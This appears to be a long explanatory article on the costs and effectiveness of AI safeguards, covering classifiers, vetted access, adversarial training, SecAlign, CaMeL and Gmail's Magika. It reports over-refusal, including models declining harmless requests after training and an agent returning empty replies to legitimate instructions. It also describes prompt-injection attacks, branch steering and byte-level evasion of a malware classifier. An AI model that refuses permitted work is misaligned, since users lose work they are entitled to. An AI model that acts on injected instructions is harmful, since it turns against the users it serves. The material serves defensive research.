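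Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the November figures from Anthropic's early testing and reports the company's statement that the safeguards remain as robust as before. If that is correct, users gained without losing any protection. An outside tester would need to measure misses as well as blocks to confirm it, because raising a threshold would also reduce blocks.

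These percentages can't be multiplied to get a current rate because they cover different products and count different things, and the July classifier had raised cybersecurity blocks in between. Anthropic said in its safety documentation for Fable 5.1 that it had kept a wider safety margin because of the model's greater hacking ability, and that the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

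Benchmarks also show how much the remaining safeguards lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, and the same model with the looser safeguards of Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. This 5.1-point loss is comparable to the accuracy gap of an adversarially trained image classifier, but it comes only from flagged tasks. On a test of scientific computing, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, a loss of less than a point. The two tests contain different tasks, so the smaller loss does not by itself show that the safeguards improved.

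More precise classifiers may not reduce the total number of false alarms if developers have to apply them to more models. Opus 5 has only narrow biology safeguards because Anthropic considers it less capable of novel research than Fable 5. Its successor, Opus 5.5, is more capable and has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Users who moved to Opus 5.5 therefore have a better model for most work, but they face new interruptions in biology.

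### Vetted access

A better classifier cannot settle every ambiguous request. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack might type the same question about a virus, so a classifier that sees only the text must either block both or let both through. With vetted access, the provider instead uses information about the person or organisation, and gives approved users a version of the model with looser safeguards.

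Anthropic runs two such schemes, the Cyber Verification Program for people who defend computer systems and the Life Sciences Verification Program for biological and medical researchers. Each loosens the safeguards in the relevant field. For example, a member of the life sciences programme can use Mythos 5.1 for professional biology but remains subject to the model's other restrictions. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described both programmes as recently expanded.

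Vetting lets an approved user apply once instead of being interrupted repeatedly. It also lets the developer keep a wide safety margin for everyone else, since the people who would suffer most from false alarms have another route. However, the developer has to check applicants and watch for stolen accounts or dishonest employees. An attacker who gets through the vetting faces weaker safeguards than an ordinary user does.

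The benefit also reaches customers late and unevenly. Fable 5 went on sale in June, but in September Anthropic had only just enrolled the first life sciences participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations. Companies with an enterprise subscription can get part of the benefit without applying to the cybersecurity programme, by using Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws.

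OpenAI has taken a similar approach. Cunningham and colleagues describe its biology safeguards as a cascade in which a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology and another that uses more compute examines those that do. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers, and offers selected institutions a less restricted service. Applicants need an existing service agreement with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things, before granting access. A student or independent researcher with the same questions would probably have to use the standard version.

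## Training and isolating language models against hostile text

A safety classifier leaves the language model unchanged. Developers can also train the model to resist hostile text, or build the surrounding software so that such text cannot determine what the system does.

In an indirect prompt injection, the hostile text is in something the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. The user is honest, unlike in a jailbreak. Injections matter most for agents, language models that can use tools to send messages, move money or change files. An agent summarising someone's inbox might obey an instruction in one of the emails to forward everything to a stranger.

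### Adversarial training on altered text

An image attack can change colour values by tiny amounts, but a text attack has to replace whole tokens. Searching for hostile prompts token by token takes a lot of computation. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) avoids this search by directly altering embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model converts tokens into, even if no real word matches the result. Latent adversarial training (LAT) alters the activations deeper in the network.

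Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, write the adversarial part of the CAT loss as

L = ln p(y | x + δ) − ln p(r | x + δ)

Here x is a harmful request, δ is the alteration, y is a harmful answer and r is a refusal. As with images, the attack raises L, and training lowers it by making the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. A second term keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those it gave before training.

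Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues tested several such methods on 100 harmful requests with five kinds of attack. They also used XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful (one might ask how to kill a frozen computer program), and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. MixAT trains on prompts found by search as well as on altered embeddings. All figures are in percent.

| Model and training | Harmful requests answered under at least one attack | Harmless XSTest requests answered | MMLU score |
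|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 100 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| Llama3-8B, CAT | 88 | 46.4 | 63.7 |
| Llama3-8B, LAT | 94 | 44.4 | 61.9 |
| Llama3-8B, MixAT | 77 | 45.6 | 61.2 |
| Llama3-8B, DAT | 36 | 46.4 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100 | 74.8 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 93 | 54.4 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT | 75 | 38.8 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 18 | 46.4 | 77.3 |

Adversarial training lowered MMLU scores by less than three points, but the share of harmless XSTest requests that the models answered fell by 20 to 36 points. A developer who tested only general knowledge would think the training had almost no drawback.

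XSTest contains only requests that look suspicious, so it overstates the effect on everyday use. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks (2024)* counted refusals on 5,700 ordinary MMLU questions. After continuous adversarial training, most of the models tested refused between 0 and 20, but Zephyr-7B refused 217, or 3.8%. With an earlier method, it refused 308. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training (2024)* reports a refusal rate of at most 0.1% on MMLU with its own method, so frequent refusals of ordinary questions are avoidable.

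CAT's protection depends heavily on the attack. With CAT, four of the five attacks each succeeded against Llama3-8B on 13% of requests or fewer, but the fifth succeeded on 88%. That attack uses a diffusion language model, which can start from a harmful answer and generate fluent prompts likely to produce it.

Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues developed, applies CAT to prompts generated in this way. Increasing the number of prompts per harmful request from one to 16 cut the fifth attack's success rate from 54% to 22%, with little change in over-refusal. Synthetic images helped image classifiers in much the same way. But DAT improves most on the attack that uses the same method that generated its training prompts. On the other four attacks, it did better overall than CAT with Qwen2.5-14B but not with Llama3-8B, so its advantage could be much smaller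 against a new kind of attack.

Newer methods also seem to improve protection more than they reduce over-refusal. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models (2026)* gives more weight to the hardest examples. It reports much lower attack success, but about the same computation and loss of usefulness as CAT and MixAT.

*Adversarial Self-Distillation (2026)* raises a further doubt about the results. A language model writes its reply one token at a time, so training that rewards a stock refusal may teach it little more than how to begin. A model that always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in an ordinary test, but the test doesn't show whether it would stop a harmful reply that had already begun.

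### Training on conflicting instructions

Over-refusal is easier to control when the training also penalises it. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to prioritise instructions from the system's operator, then the application's developer, then the user and finally any text that a tool returns. The model follows a lower-priority instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-priority ones.

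For each exercise, a second language model wrote a hostile message, tried it on the model in training, and revised it using the result. A short program then checked whether the final reply followed the higher-priority instruction, for example by keeping a PIN secret. Some exercises contained harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure.

| Measure (%) | Before | After |
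|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the higher instruction, average of 16 tests | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Obeyed it against human attackers who adapted to the model | 63.8 | 88.2 |
| Handled harmless requests, test similar to the training | 79 | 100 |
| Handled harmless requests, separate test | 91 | 90 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 83 | 83 |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's older o1 | 71 | 66 |

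The one-point fall on the separate test is better evidence about over-refusal than the rise to 100%, because the separate test is less similar to the training. The largest losses were in ordinary conversation, where the share of answers preferred to o1's fell by five points and a user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Human attackers still succeeded about 12% of the time, down from 36%.

### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

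An agent's software usually knows which text came from the user and which came from a document, so it can label them. SecAlign trains the model to take instructions only from the user's part. Suppose the user asks for a recipe and the document contains the word "Omelette". The developer adds an unrelated question about the origins of yoga to the document, then pairs a preferred answer, the recipe, with a rejected one about yoga. Training lowers

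L = −ln σ( β · [ ln( π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x) ) − ln( π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x) ) ] )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to input x, and π₀ is that probability before this training. The preferred answer is y_w and the rejected one is y_l. The function σ(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β sets how strongly the model responds to the preference. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at ln 2, or 0.69. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely, and the yoga answer less likely, than before training.

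*SecAlign* (2024) reported that this cut the success rate of the strongest tested injection to 8% without making the model less useful. The claim did not hold in tests on agents. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) used AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack with 35 attacker goals to make 949 attacked cases. WASP is a similar test on web pages. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B, in percent.

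| Measure | Undefended | Injections almost always last in training | Injections first or last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8 | 15.5 | 84.5 |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.7 | 0 | 1.9 |
| WASP tasks completed, no attack | 62.2 | 48.6 | 59.5 |
| MMLU score | 86.3 | 82.1 | 85.9 |

The original method always placed the injected instruction at the end of the document, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction, even when it came from the user. When a user asked the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, it returned an empty reply. An agent that does nothing also resists every injection, so an attack success rate of 0% means little unless the share of tasks completed is also reported.

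Chen and colleagues fixed this by placing about half of the injections at the beginning. They also generated the training answers with the undefended model, because answers from an older model again reduced AgentDojo completion to 15.5%. With both changes, the largest loss across eight tests of usefulness was 2.7 points. AgentDojo completion rose from 59.8% to 84.5%, but this gain appears to be specific to this Llama model and is not a reason to expect injection training to improve agents in general. The finished model needs no extra computation to run.

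### How CaMeL isolates untrusted text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, doesn't rely on a model to recognise an attack. It uses two language models. A planner decides what to do but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but cannot use tools. Suppose a user asks the agent to email Sam a summary of some meeting notes:

1. The planner receives only the request and a description of the tools. It writes a complete program before the agent opens any file: read the notes, ask the quarantined model to summarise them, send the summary to Sam.
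2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the notes and stores them in a variable. The planner doesn't see the contents.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary, which the interpreter stores in another variable. The interpreter also records that the summary came from the notes and who may read them.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the action against a security policy. The policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

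If the notes contain an instruction to forward all files to a stranger, the quarantined model may be fooled into repeating it in the summary. The program still won't forward the files, because it has no step for doing so and nothing in the notes can add one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*

The policy covers a different risk. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to whoever organised the meeting, the address would come from the notes, and an attacker could change it. The program would then run as planned but email the wrong person. The interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted file, so a suitable policy can block the email.

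### AgentDojo with and without CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to test teams of agents, in which one agent delegates work to several others, each running CaMeL. The GPT-4o figures come from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) and apply to the original benchmark. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks succeeding without CaMeL | Attacks succeeding with CaMeL |
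|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.0 | 53.6 | 57.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 24.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks from 84 to 71 out of 97 with GPT-5.5, and from 76 to 37 with GPT-4.1. The margins of error are up to ten points either way, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues took the CaMeL figure for GPT-4o from earlier published results instead of running it themselves. Even so, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security (2025)* overstates CaMeL's task performance by calling it comparable to an undefended agent's.

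CaMeL's effect on Claude Fable 5 is hard to judge because the model often refused these tasks even when there was no attack. If we exclude every task it refused, its loss shrinks from 15.5 points to 6.7. But it refused 52 tasks and failed only 30 without CaMeL, so at least 22 of the refusals must have happened only with CaMeL. Excluding them probably hides part of CaMeL's effect.

Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can open a second file if the first shows that it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allowed for this. The program may also continue with the wrong data, for example when a tool has no readings for the requested dates and returns those for nearby dates instead.

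Stronger models generally plan ahead better, but not uniformly. On a second benchmark, which consists of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate by 5.4 points, from 87.5% to 82.1%, and Fable 5's by 21.4 points. These tests used no security policies, so the fixed program alone caused the losses. A strict policy could also block legitimate actions.

CaMeL also takes more computation and time. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the median AgentDojo task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL. *ToolFence (2026)* measured the delay on 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max, and the average rose from 6.31 seconds to 81.7, almost 13 times as long. ToolFence's developers had an interest in the comparison because theirs is a competing defence, with a delay of 10.3 seconds in the same test. Much of CaMeL's delay came from repeated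 calls to the model while CaMeL wrote and ran the program, and another implementation might need fewer calls.

### Agents that operate a computer screen

Isolation is harder for an agent that clicks through ordinary software, because its next step usually depends on what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out alternatives in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo.

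They report that the system keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance, counting a task as done if any of five attempts works. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears to have completed 109 tasks undefended. The isolated system completed 62 of those within five attempts, but only 31, or 28%, on the first. A user who gets only one attempt should expect the lower figure, although an undefended agent wouldn't repeat all 109 successes either.

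The isolated agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended one. An alternative design, which calls the planner again at every step with the untrusted text hidden, used 29.6 times as many for a similar completion rate. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use (2026)* found that another flexible design used 7.5 times as many planner tokens, many of them in long instructions to the planner. Caching those instructions between steps reduced the overhead.

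### Where the guarantee stops

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a step to the program, but the text can still influence which planned steps run. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. If the plan says to close any cookie notice, an advertiser can disguise a banner as one and get the agent to click it. They tried to detect this by comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and by asking a second model, but both checks failed against some attacks. Policies help little here because what a click does depends on what is under the pointer.

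The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. The few successful attacks in the AgentDojo table all happened because one agent put text it had read into its instructions to another, whose planner then treated the text as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass such text through a separate channel that the planner can't read. No attacks succeeded after this change, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell from 73.2% to 66.0% and GPT-4.1's from 38.1% to 24.7%.

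The interpreter can also contain errors. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that it can label a value as trusted even when untrusted data indirectly determined that value. CaMeL treats all user input as trusted, so it offers no protection against jailbreaks.

### Comparing a lower risk with a guarantee

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a simpler defence than CaMeL on AgentDojo. They put a language model between the tools and the agent to delete anything that looked like an injected instruction. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 74.1% of ordinary tasks, 20 percentage points more than with CaMeL, and no attack succeeded, which matched CaMeL's security. They attribute such results partly to the benchmark's weak attacks. On another benchmark, the same filter let 16.3% of attacks through, although some of those were harmless actions that the benchmark counted as attacks.

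The same difficulty arises with GPT-5.5, which resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. Isolation lowered its completion rate by 13.4 points, and there were no successful attacks left to prevent, so it brought no measurable gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding that the model is immune, because injections succeeded against every leading model tested in a large public competition. CaMeL's benefit is protection against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain, including ones nobody has invented yet, so no score on a fixed set of attacks can measure it.

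A trained model's remaining failures matter more when an attacker can keep trying. If each injection has a 1.9% chance of success, as in the Meta-SecAlign result, and attempts are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one of 100 will succeed. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better, as happened with many image defences that later failed re-testing. With CaMeL, repeated attempts don't help an attacker add an action to the program, provided the interpreter works correctly.

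Training suits agents whose work is hard to plan in advance, since they can still choose actions based on what they read. CaMeL is better for repetitive work with serious consequences, such as paying invoices, where the steps are known and an unplanned one is probably a mistake. Developers can also combine the two by using an injection-trained model as CaMeL's quarantined reader. That model would be less likely to return a false summary or a wrong address, and even a successful injection couldn't add an action.

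## Why organisations leave the defences out

Researchers commonly present the loss of accuracy as an obstacle to using adversarial training, sometimes with little evidence. Wang, Ye and colleagues, who developed the 2026 Robust Alignment method, write that the loss "seriously hinders its real-world application", but they cite nine papers for the loss itself and none for its effect on adoption. Bunzel suggests that a ten-point loss could make a model unusable, but this is also a judgement, not based on any organisation's decision. Mink, Kaur and colleagues wrote in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023) that nobody yet knew how developers in industry viewed such trade-offs.

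An accuracy loss can deter an organisation only if someone there knows about the attack, thinks it might happen and has considered a defence. Interviews and surveys suggest that many organisations never consider one.

### What practitioners say

Most of these studies are about "adversarial machine learning", which includes altered inputs but also poisoning, where an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, and model stealing, where an attacker copies a model by querying it.

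For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected their models. They spoke to the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security at each one, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in fields such as cybersecurity, banking and healthcare, so this group should have been unusually alert to attacks.

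Even so, only three of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer said they secured their machine learning systems. The other 22 said they lacked the right tools. (The paper's introduction puts the number lacking tools at 25 out of 28, but its findings and table both give 22 out of 25.) Five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said their organisation's main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and attacks on models looked "futuristic".

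The reasons that Siva Kumar and colleagues report do not include accuracy loss. When they asked each organisation which attack would affect it most, ten chose poisoning and only two chose adversarial examples. Adversarial training doesn't protect against poisoned data, and in Weng and colleagues' experiments it made planted backdoors more effective. Even with no accuracy loss, it would not have addressed the main worry of most of these organisations.

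Some organisations assumed the problem was already solved. Many security analysts expected popular programming toolkits such as TensorFlow to be secure against these attacks because large companies had released them. Ten of the 28 organisations rented machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports interviews with 15 practitioners, nine of whom believed that techniques they already used would protect them. One interviewee couldn't see what an attacker would gain. All 13 who mentioned a defence named ordinary security measures such as passwords or encryption. Eight mentioned something that would help against attacks on models, though they often didn't think of it as a security measure.

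*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, the largest sample among these studies. How much defence an organisation had correlated with whether it had faced threats or expected to become a target. This is more informative than a list of complaints because it relates what organisations did to what they expected. However, the correlation may arise because organisations with better defences notice more attacks.

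Mink and colleagues looked for barriers to using defences. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing site Upwork and interviewed them for an average of 80 minutes. The job advertisement didn't mention security, so it shouldn't have attracted people with a particular interest in it. Nearly half the participants did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one of the 21 had ever implemented a defence against it.

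The first barrier was education. Participants learned what their projects, employers and courses required, which almost never included attacks on models. Three had studied the subject at university and could name at least one threat, but none of them could describe a defence concretely. Almost nobody tested a model against attacks before release, and nobody monitored one for attacks afterwards.

Companies also made it hard to act on any concern. Responsibility for defending a model was often unclear, machine learning and security teams worked separately, and participants lacked defences that were ready for production use. Mink and colleagues add that companies prioritised other objectives, which could well include accuracy. Accuracy loss may therefore still be a barrier, but their study identifies several others that arise before anyone decides whether to accept it.

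Some of these participants may have been right to do nothing. They worked on tasks such as forecasting sales, estimating property values and predicting deliveries, where it is hard to see who would alter the inputs or how. Only one participant recalled being assigned a task that explicitly considered such attacks. That participant worked for a defence contractor and said the team saw them "all the time".

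### The survey in which accuracy came first

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked 12 professionals how security practices might affect a machine learning project. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, they report that 68% expected the larger impact to be on accuracy, 16% on time and 16% on the model's overall performance.

With 12 respondents, 68% is about eight people. More importantly, these three effects are the only answers reported for the question. A respondent who thought that nobody would attack the model, or that another team should deal with it, had no way to say so. The question was also about the likely effects of security practices, so a respondent could expect a loss of accuracy without having rejected a defence because of it.

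When Kakkad and colleagues asked separately about ethics, convenience and money, respondents rated ethics the most important reason for adopting defences, followed by convenience. Ethics may have ranked first partly because people like to give that answer in surveys. The result also shows how much the reasons people give depend on the options offered.

The survey also found that people who had studied or worked in cybersecurity were more likely to be concerned about attacks, while a machine learning background made no significant difference. This is weak evidence because the survey had so few respondents, but it fits Mink and colleagues' finding that many practitioners regard security and machine learning as separate fields.

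### Ranking the reasons

The table lists the reasons roughly in order of how well these studies support them. The order is a judgement, because the studies used different questions and their percentages aren't directly comparable.

| Reason | Study | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise or tools | Siva Kumar and colleagues | 22 of 25 organisations lacked the right tools, and only 5 of 28 had working knowledge |
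| Lack of expertise or tools | Mink and colleagues | Nearly half of 21 practitioners did not know about the attacks |
| No perceived threat | *Machine Learning Security in Industry* | The amount of defence depended on past threats or the expected chance of being a target |
| No perceived threat | Siva Kumar and colleagues | The emphasis was still on traditional attacks such as phishing and malware |
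| Reliance on other security | *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* | 9 of 15 believed their existing techniques protected them |
| Reliance on other security | Siva Kumar and colleagues | Analysts expected toolkits to be secure already |
| No owner for the problem | Mink and colleagues | Responsibility was unclear and teams were isolated |
| No owner for the problem | Siva Kumar and colleagues | Only 6 of 28 organisations were ready to assign staff |
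| Cost in accuracy | Kakkad and colleagues | About 8 of 12 expected accuracy to suffer most |

Practitioners' lack of knowledge also limits how often accuracy loss could be the reason for leaving the defences out. Nearly half of Mink and colleagues' participants had never heard of adversarial attacks, so they can't have rejected adversarial training because of its effect on accuracy. In the 2020 interviews, 23 of the 28 organisations lacked a working knowledge of the subject, so few could have made an informed comparison between accuracy and robustness.

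Accuracy loss might still discourage deployment indirectly. If toolmakers have not made adversarial training into a finished product because customers would lose accuracy, practitioners would experience this as a lack of tools. None of these studies interviewed toolmakers about this. Accuracy could also become a more common objection as more people learn about the defences and try them.

Stated reasons have other weaknesses as evidence. An employee may not know why a manager refused to pay for a defence, and it is easier to tell an interviewer that the organisation lacks the tools than that it decided not to protect its customers. The samples, apart from the survey of 139, are small, and all the participants chose to take part. Siva Kumar and colleagues left out startups, and most of the organisations they studied operated in the United States or Europe. Mink and colleagues acknowledge that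 freelancers on Upwork may differ from permanent staff.

Most of the answers also predate the widespread use of language model agents. Even the survey published in 2026 recruited some of its participants at a conference in 2023. An organisation whose agent reads emails from strangers might now give different reasons, since prompt injection is easier to understand than an invisible change to a photograph.

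None of these studies varied the accuracy loss and recorded what organisations then did. A direct test might offer similar companies the same protection with a loss of one, five or ten percentage points and count how many adopted it. Without such a test, the surveys can show that other reasons are common, but not how many more organisations would use a defence that had no effect on accuracy.

### What attackers do

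Practitioners who see little threat may be right. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022) argues that attackers of deployed systems use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given adversarial defences a low priority. The team included researchers from universities and companies such as Meta.

Researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the company's detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages and passed them to experts for review.

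The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest and found simple tricks known for decades. Most of the detector's failures came from natural changes that its developers couldn't have predicted. In this system, anomaly detection addressed a more common problem than adversarial training would have, and the company was already using a basic form of it by sending uncertain cases to people.

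However, the sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. A successful gradient attack could make the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless, so the experts would never have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

A phishing contest in 2021 gave further evidence that attackers can evade a detector by relying on their own knowledge of phishing. Participants had to get past the detector with as few queries as possible, and the teams in first and third place both relied on such knowledge. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. A criminal paying for staff time might prefer the quicker method, although a researcher who counted only queries would rate it less effective.

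Other layers of security make attacks harder too. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The top layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also waits before responding, so a spammer may not find out what triggered the response.

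*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same reasoning to network intrusion detection systems, which look for attacks in computer traffic. An outsider normally can't see the model's parameters or query it, and the measurements it uses are too closely related for an attacker to change one freely. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have high overhead and little benefit in this field. This objection to their overhead depends on the threat being small.

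*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, along with research described as "practical" or "real-world". In some cases, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. The paper argues that precautions other than a robust model could have reduced the risk.

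### Attacks on deployed classifiers

Mink and colleagues do, however, list documented attacks on working systems. Criminals got past the facial recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, to impersonate victims, and attackers poisoned VirusTotal's malware detection so that it labelled harmless files as malicious. Mink and colleagues add that such attacks are hard to detect, so public reports may understate how often they happen.

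Researchers have also defeated classifiers that protect very large numbers of people. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* reports a complete bypass of the image classifier that Google Chrome uses to detect phishing pages. The altered pages still looked good enough to use for phishing. This shows that a deployed product had the weakness, but not that criminals had exploited it.

The most detailed example comes from Gmail. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, a neural network that identifies the type of an attached file so that Gmail can send it to the right malware scanner. If Magika misclassifies a PDF, the PDF scanner may never examine it.

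Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Nasr and colleagues used gradients to find the bytes with the most influence on its output, then changed only those that could vary without damaging the file, such as bytes inside a comment. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases across seven common file types.

They also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own, with Gmail's permission. Some conditions were favourable. They picked a file that popular antivirus programs didn't recognise and removed its ".pdf" extension, since Gmail appeared to send files with that extension straight to the PDF scanner. The recipient's computer then had to recognise the file without its extension, as the version of Linux they tested did.

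Organisations often feel safe because outsiders usually can't see a deployed model's parameters, but Gmail was using the same parameters as the version of Magika that Google had published. Keeping a retrained version private would have helped only partly, because attacks developed on one substitute model still worked 35% of the time with ten bytes changed, and training more substitutes raised the success rate considerably.

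Gmail, like Facebook, had several layers of security. But Magika's output determined which scanner ran next, so one mistake could disable a later layer. An organisation that relies on other layers needs to check whether they would still work if its classifier failed.

Nasr and colleagues agree that very few cases are known of real attackers using gradients to harm a production system, because an easier method usually exists. Their result is compatible with that of Apruzzese and colleagues, since gradient attacks can work against deployed classifiers even if most attackers so far seem not to have needed them.

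### How Google chose a defence for Gmail

The Gmail work also includes a rare account of a team testing adversarial training for a real product and deciding against it. Training Magika to resist changes of up to ten bytes lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training it to resist changes of up to 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. The two-point loss would mean 20,000 more files with the wrong type in every million. Nasr and colleagues note that even a small drop matters in a system with millions of users.

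The team had other good reasons to reject adversarial training besides the loss of accuracy. An attacker could copy the training method to build better substitute models, which would make the defence less effective over time. Attacks also succeeded almost every time once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had allowed for. Nothing prevents a malware author from changing a few more bytes, since the file doesn't have to look convincing to anyone.

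The researchers chose a different defence, which scrambles the bytes before the classifier reads them. It uses a secret key and one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally takes many rounds. Changing one byte of the file then alters up to four scrambled bytes in a way that an attacker without the key can't easily predict. They didn't use full AES because it would have made the classifier too sensitive to tiny changes. Google trained a private model on scrambled input and deployed it in Gmail.

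Scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. The team reports that one round had little effect on accuracy, but more rounds lowered it significantly. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The defence would not stop someone who obtained the key and the private model, and an attacker who could make enough queries could still get past it.

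Accuracy loss therefore influenced which defence Gmail used, but Google still defended the classifier. This is a single case, and an unusual one, because specialists in attacking neural networks had just shown Google how to get malware past it. Few organisations receive such clear evidence of a threat or have the staff to design an alternative defence.

Anthropic expected people to misuse its language model Claude Fable 5, and it released the model with almost all biology questions blocked, a far more noticeable drawback than a two-point loss of accuracy. It then spent months reducing the false alarms. The company had other motives, including its public commitments on safety, so the expected misuse may not fully explain its decision. But the case shows that an organisation convinced of a serious threat may deploy a defence with large drawbacks and reduce them later.

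## When a defence is worth its cost

Google and Anthropic had strong reasons to expect attacks. Most organisations don't know how often anyone attacks their models, but they can calculate how common attacks must be for a defence to do more good than harm.

Suppose attackers alter a share q of all inputs, and a standard model gets every altered input wrong. Let s be its clean accuracy, and let c and r be the clean and robust accuracy of a defended model. The overall accuracy of each model is then:

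standard: (1 − q) · s

defended: (1 − q) · c + q · r

The defended model gains q · r on attacked inputs and loses (1 − q) · (s − c) on the others. If L is the lost accuracy, s − c, the gain and the loss are equal when q is

q* = L / (L + r)

This is the break-even attack rate. Above it, the defended model is right more often overall.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench is 5.90 points less accurate than the best standard model and has 75.28% robust accuracy. Its break-even rate is 5.9/(5.9 + 75.28), or about 7.3%. If attackers altered 72,700 images in a million, the defended model would get about 54,700 of those right, but it would get about 54,700 more of the unaltered images wrong than the standard model would. For the most robust ImageNet model, the break-even rate is 12.2/(12.2 + 62.12), or about 16.4%.

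The break-even rate depends far more on the lost accuracy than on the robust accuracy. Raising the CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy to its clean accuracy of 93.6% would lower the break-even rate only from 7.3% to 5.9%. Halving the accuracy loss instead would lower it to 3.8%.

Bunzel avoided combining lost accuracy and robust accuracy into one number because any weighting of the two hides information. That is a good reason to report both, but an organisation choosing between two models still has to decide how much each one matters.

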